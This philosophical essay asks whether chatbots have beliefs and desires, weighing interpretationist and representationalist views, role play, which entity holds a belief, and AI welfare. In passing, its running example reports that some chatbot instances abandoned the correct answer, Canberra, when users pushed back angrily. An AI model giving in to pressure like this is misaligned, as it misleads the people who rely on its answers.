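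It is less surprising that the internal states fare better than the behaviour once we notice that the theories of representation they consider require much less than Harman's argument from the conference does. A state can carry information about Canberra without having one part for the city and another for being a capital. Studying internal states also doesn't remove the need to study behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers the proposal that an inner state is a belief if it plays the role that common sense gives to beliefs. It argues that the tools now used to find such states face ecological worries, roughly about whether a test in artificial conditions shows how the state works in ordinary use.

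In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take a position closer to Dennett's. Their definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. In a comment on pauldfr's newsletter, Goldstein called this view "objective interpretationism". He said that tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, which requires that they help explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour. Nobody concludes that tectonic plates are merely "as if" objects, and he thought we shouldn't conclude that about beliefs either. He added that the best theory needn't include any structured inner representations.

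The newsletter's author replied that plates seem more than "as if" because geologists infer that they exist as causes. Harman would have a similar reservation, since his argument about Ned also infers beliefs from the best explanation of what people do, but treats those beliefs as states with effects. Goldstein can say that the chatbot warned the visitor because it believed the House was in Canberra. But if no particular state of the chatbot was that belief, the belief can't have caused the warning in the way that one plate pushes up another.

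Lederman had earlier used interpretationism to solve a different problem. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on meaning that people have already put into words. This view can explain much new text, because new sentences may inherit their meaning from the human sentences they derive from, but it has trouble with new names. Suppose a chatbot writes a program, calls it "Wombat", and later tells the user that Wombat has crashed. No human author ever used the name for that program, so the name can't have inherited its reference from one. Its reference can be explained if the chatbot intended to refer to the program, and an interpretationist can say that it did. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that this doesn't require the chatbot to be conscious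 or even intelligent, since an interpretationist may attribute beliefs to very simple creatures.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*. They hold that systems like ChatGPT fully possess understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question, rather than from the details of the computation or a theory of mind. Then they apply general links between mental capacities. If ChatGPT answered the question, it knew the answer, and if it knew the answer, it believed it. When sceptics say the models lack something, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever argue either that the models have it or that thinkers don't need it. They often support the second reply by comparing models with people whose capacities vary.

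The argument depends on what "answered" means. If it means only producing suitable words, then answering doesn't imply knowledge, because a speaking clock produces suitable words and so would Block's lookup table. If it means what it ordinarily means for a person, a sceptic will deny that the chatbot answered. The hundred replies support the argument better, because they give us a reason to prefer the stronger description that doesn't depend on how natural that description sounds.

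Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to chatbots. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not real belief requires more. This lets people discuss what a chatbot takes the capital of Australia to be without first agreeing on a theory of belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers's paper sidesteps the interesting problems by leaving out experience. Dennett would instead object that the prefix is unnecessary if the interpretation predicts the chatbot's behaviour reliably and extensively. If it doesn't, "quasi-belief" may make a patchy set of abilities sound more uniform than it is.

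In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel says that facts about a creature's actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience determine what it believes. Like Dennett, he doesn't care how the creature works inside, but he includes experience in the pattern. If the woman saw a map that marked Sydney as the capital, she would feel surprised as well as say that it was wrong. A chatbot without experience could match only part of this pattern, however well it did on the hundred messages.

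### Imitation and role play

People readily find meaning in text, and chatbots learn to write by predicting text that people wrote. The paper that made the phrase "stochastic parrots" famous warned of "the tendency of human interlocutors to impute meaning where there is none" (quoted in ACM Queue). Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, was careful to write that such models *seem* to hold conversations and offer advice, because he was asking whether they really do.

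In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a chatbot's outputs could have literal meanings only if the chatbot had certain kinds of intention, which it can't plausibly have. They conclude that its outputs have no literal meaning. On their view, a chatbot that answers "Canberra" doesn't state that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Interpretationists will reject the claim about intentions, because they attribute intentions on the same grounds as beliefs. The argument therefore gives them no independent reason to stop attributing the belief about Canberra. Others may reply that intentions aren't needed because a word gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply. The conceptual roles they consider lie wholly within the system, whereas Harman's extend to perception and action, so he can say more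 about a chatbot that reads road signs and books tickets than about one that only produces text.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that the outputs are literally meaningless but tries to explain why we can learn from them. Mallory argues that when we talk to a chatbot, we play a kind of make-believe in which its outputs count as statements. The game is useful because, like an instrument reading, it is tied to facts about the world. This explains how a traveller can learn from a chatbot where the parliament is. But pretending that a tree stump is a bear doesn't normally help anyone predict what the stump will do. If pretending that the chatbot has beliefs lets us predict its replies to messages it has never received, Dennett would say that we have found a real pattern and no longer need the pretence.

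The idea of role play is harder to dismiss. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether it could make sense to speak of consciousness in systems that are "mere" simulacra of human behaviour, and whose conversation we can regard as role play. On this picture, the underlying model can play a very wide range of characters, and developers train it to play a helpful assistant most of the time. The answer "Canberra" then belongs to the assistant character.

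In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues illustrated the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who has agreed to think of an object normally has one in mind from the start. A chatbot can answer "it is smaller than a car" and "it is not alive" without having settled on an object. Within a single game, its replies look just like the person's, but if we go back and have it produce its last reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

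This is good evidence against attributing to the chatbot the belief that the object is, say, a teapot. An interpretationist can accept this evidence, because what the chatbot would have said on another run is part of its behaviour. Harman can say that the person has an explicit representation of the object and the chatbot doesn't. A chatbot that wrote the object down in private notes before the game would be more like the person. But the example doesn't carry over to capitals, because role play doesn't leave the capital of Australia open in the way it leaves the object open. In the invented test, the chatbot gave the same answer to all 20 versions of the plain question.

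*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sorts the sceptical arguments into two strategies. One tries to show that the apparently intelligent behaviour isn't robust because it breaks down in slightly different circumstances. The other offers an account of how the behaviour arose that makes a mental explanation seem unnecessary. The paper finds that neither rules out all attributions, and concludes that ordinary practice gives us some reason, though not a conclusive one, to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs. It recommends more caution about consciousness. On Dennett's view, a failure of robustness directly undermines the attribution, because the pattern of behaviour is what makes it true. An alternative explanation is a bigger problem for Harman, since it competes with the claim that a belief caused the behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace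 such disputes to deeper disagreements about language and cognition, which would explain why people who have seen the same replies still disagree.

### Which thing believes it?

When the woman says "Canberra", the belief is clearly hers. "The chatbot", however, could refer to several things. Congdon's list of the candidates Chalmers considers includes the model, a set of weights that may serve millions of users at once; the copy running on particular machines; a virtual instance, which need not stay on one machine; and the thread, a single conversation as it continues over time.

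Chalmers argues that when we talk with a chatbot, we are talking to a virtual entity bound to a conversation thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains this with his comparison to a shopping cart on a website. Different computers may store and update the cart, but its owner finds the same items in it each time she looks. The cart is neither a single computer nor a fiction. Similarly, a conversation can continue even though different machines produce successive replies. The essay contrasts the virtual entity with Frodo, who can't respond to a reader.

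Goldstein told pauldfr that much talk of role play comes from a mistaken attempt to find one set of beliefs for a whole model. If each conversation is its own agent, a chatbot that says Australia's capital is Canberra in one conversation and a character who says it is Sydney in another are no more inconsistent than two people who disagree.

The researcher started a new conversation for each message, so on Goldstein's view she tested 100 believers once each rather than one believer 100 times. Of the 20 agents that faced angry users, 13 answered "Canberra" and seven gave in. All 100 agents began from the same weights, so the replies of the others are still a guide to what any one agent would have done with a different message.

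Harman's view suggests dividing the beliefs between the model and the thread. The state that leads to "Canberra" is presumably in the weights, which outlast any conversation. If that state is an explicit belief, it seems to belong more to the model than to the thread. But if a user mentions that her flight leaves on Tuesday, that information exists only in the conversation, so it naturally belongs to the thread. Dennett would have less use for this division. Weights on a disk produce no behaviour, so he would always be interpreting a running system, usually in a conversation.

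The belief might also belong to the character the chatbot plays. Some philosophers hold that a character can persist even if several copies of a model take turns producing it, provided its psychology continues. A character who thinks Australia's capital is Sydney may be as predictable, for an hour, as the assistant who thinks it is Canberra. When an actor plays a man who believes the capital is Sydney, we attribute that belief to the man in the play, though the actor knows better. Whether a chatbot is similar depends on what it does when the user interrupts the role-play. If it drops the part and gives her correct directions, we have reason to attribute the correct belief to whatever produces the character. If it never drops the part, we have much weaker evidence of a better-informed actor behind the character.

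Jonathan Birch has discussed the possibility that a single conscious subject stands behind all the characters. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* relates this "shoggoth hypothesis" to the view that the subject is the base model, and contrasts it with the view that each conversation has its own subject. Shanahan (2025) doubts that ordinary ways of talking about a self will fit such disembodied systems at all. A belief about Canberra doesn't require us to settle who the subject is, because we can say which system gives the right directions without saying whether that system is conscious.

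### Belief, desire and welfare

Whether something has beliefs matters more when its welfare may depend on the answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a way of planning, have beliefs and desires according to the leading theories of both. If a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what it wants, such agents might have lives that go well or badly. One of them, in a simulated town, began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The paper argues that without this goal, little would unify the agent's many conversations that day or explain why a party gradually took shape. Bennett required this kind of unity before explaining an animal's behaviour by what it wants.

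Dennett's view helps the argument most, since nobody has to find a desire inside the agent, but it also attributes desires very easily. On that view even a thermostat wants, in a minimal sense, the room to be at 20 degrees, and few people would think a broken boiler makes its life go worse. The argument therefore needs to specify how rich a pattern must be before it matters morally, or what else is necessary. Harman's view sets a higher standard, but the party planner may meet part of it unusually clearly, because its goal is a stored English sentence and it considers its goals when deciding what to attend to. A defender would still have to show that the sentence functions enough like a desire, and not only as an instruction. We can't tell from either view whether the agent feels disappointed when nobody comes. If each conversation is a separate believer, closing a window might end something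 with desires of its own. If the believer is the model, the same desire may be satisfied in one window and frustrated in the next.
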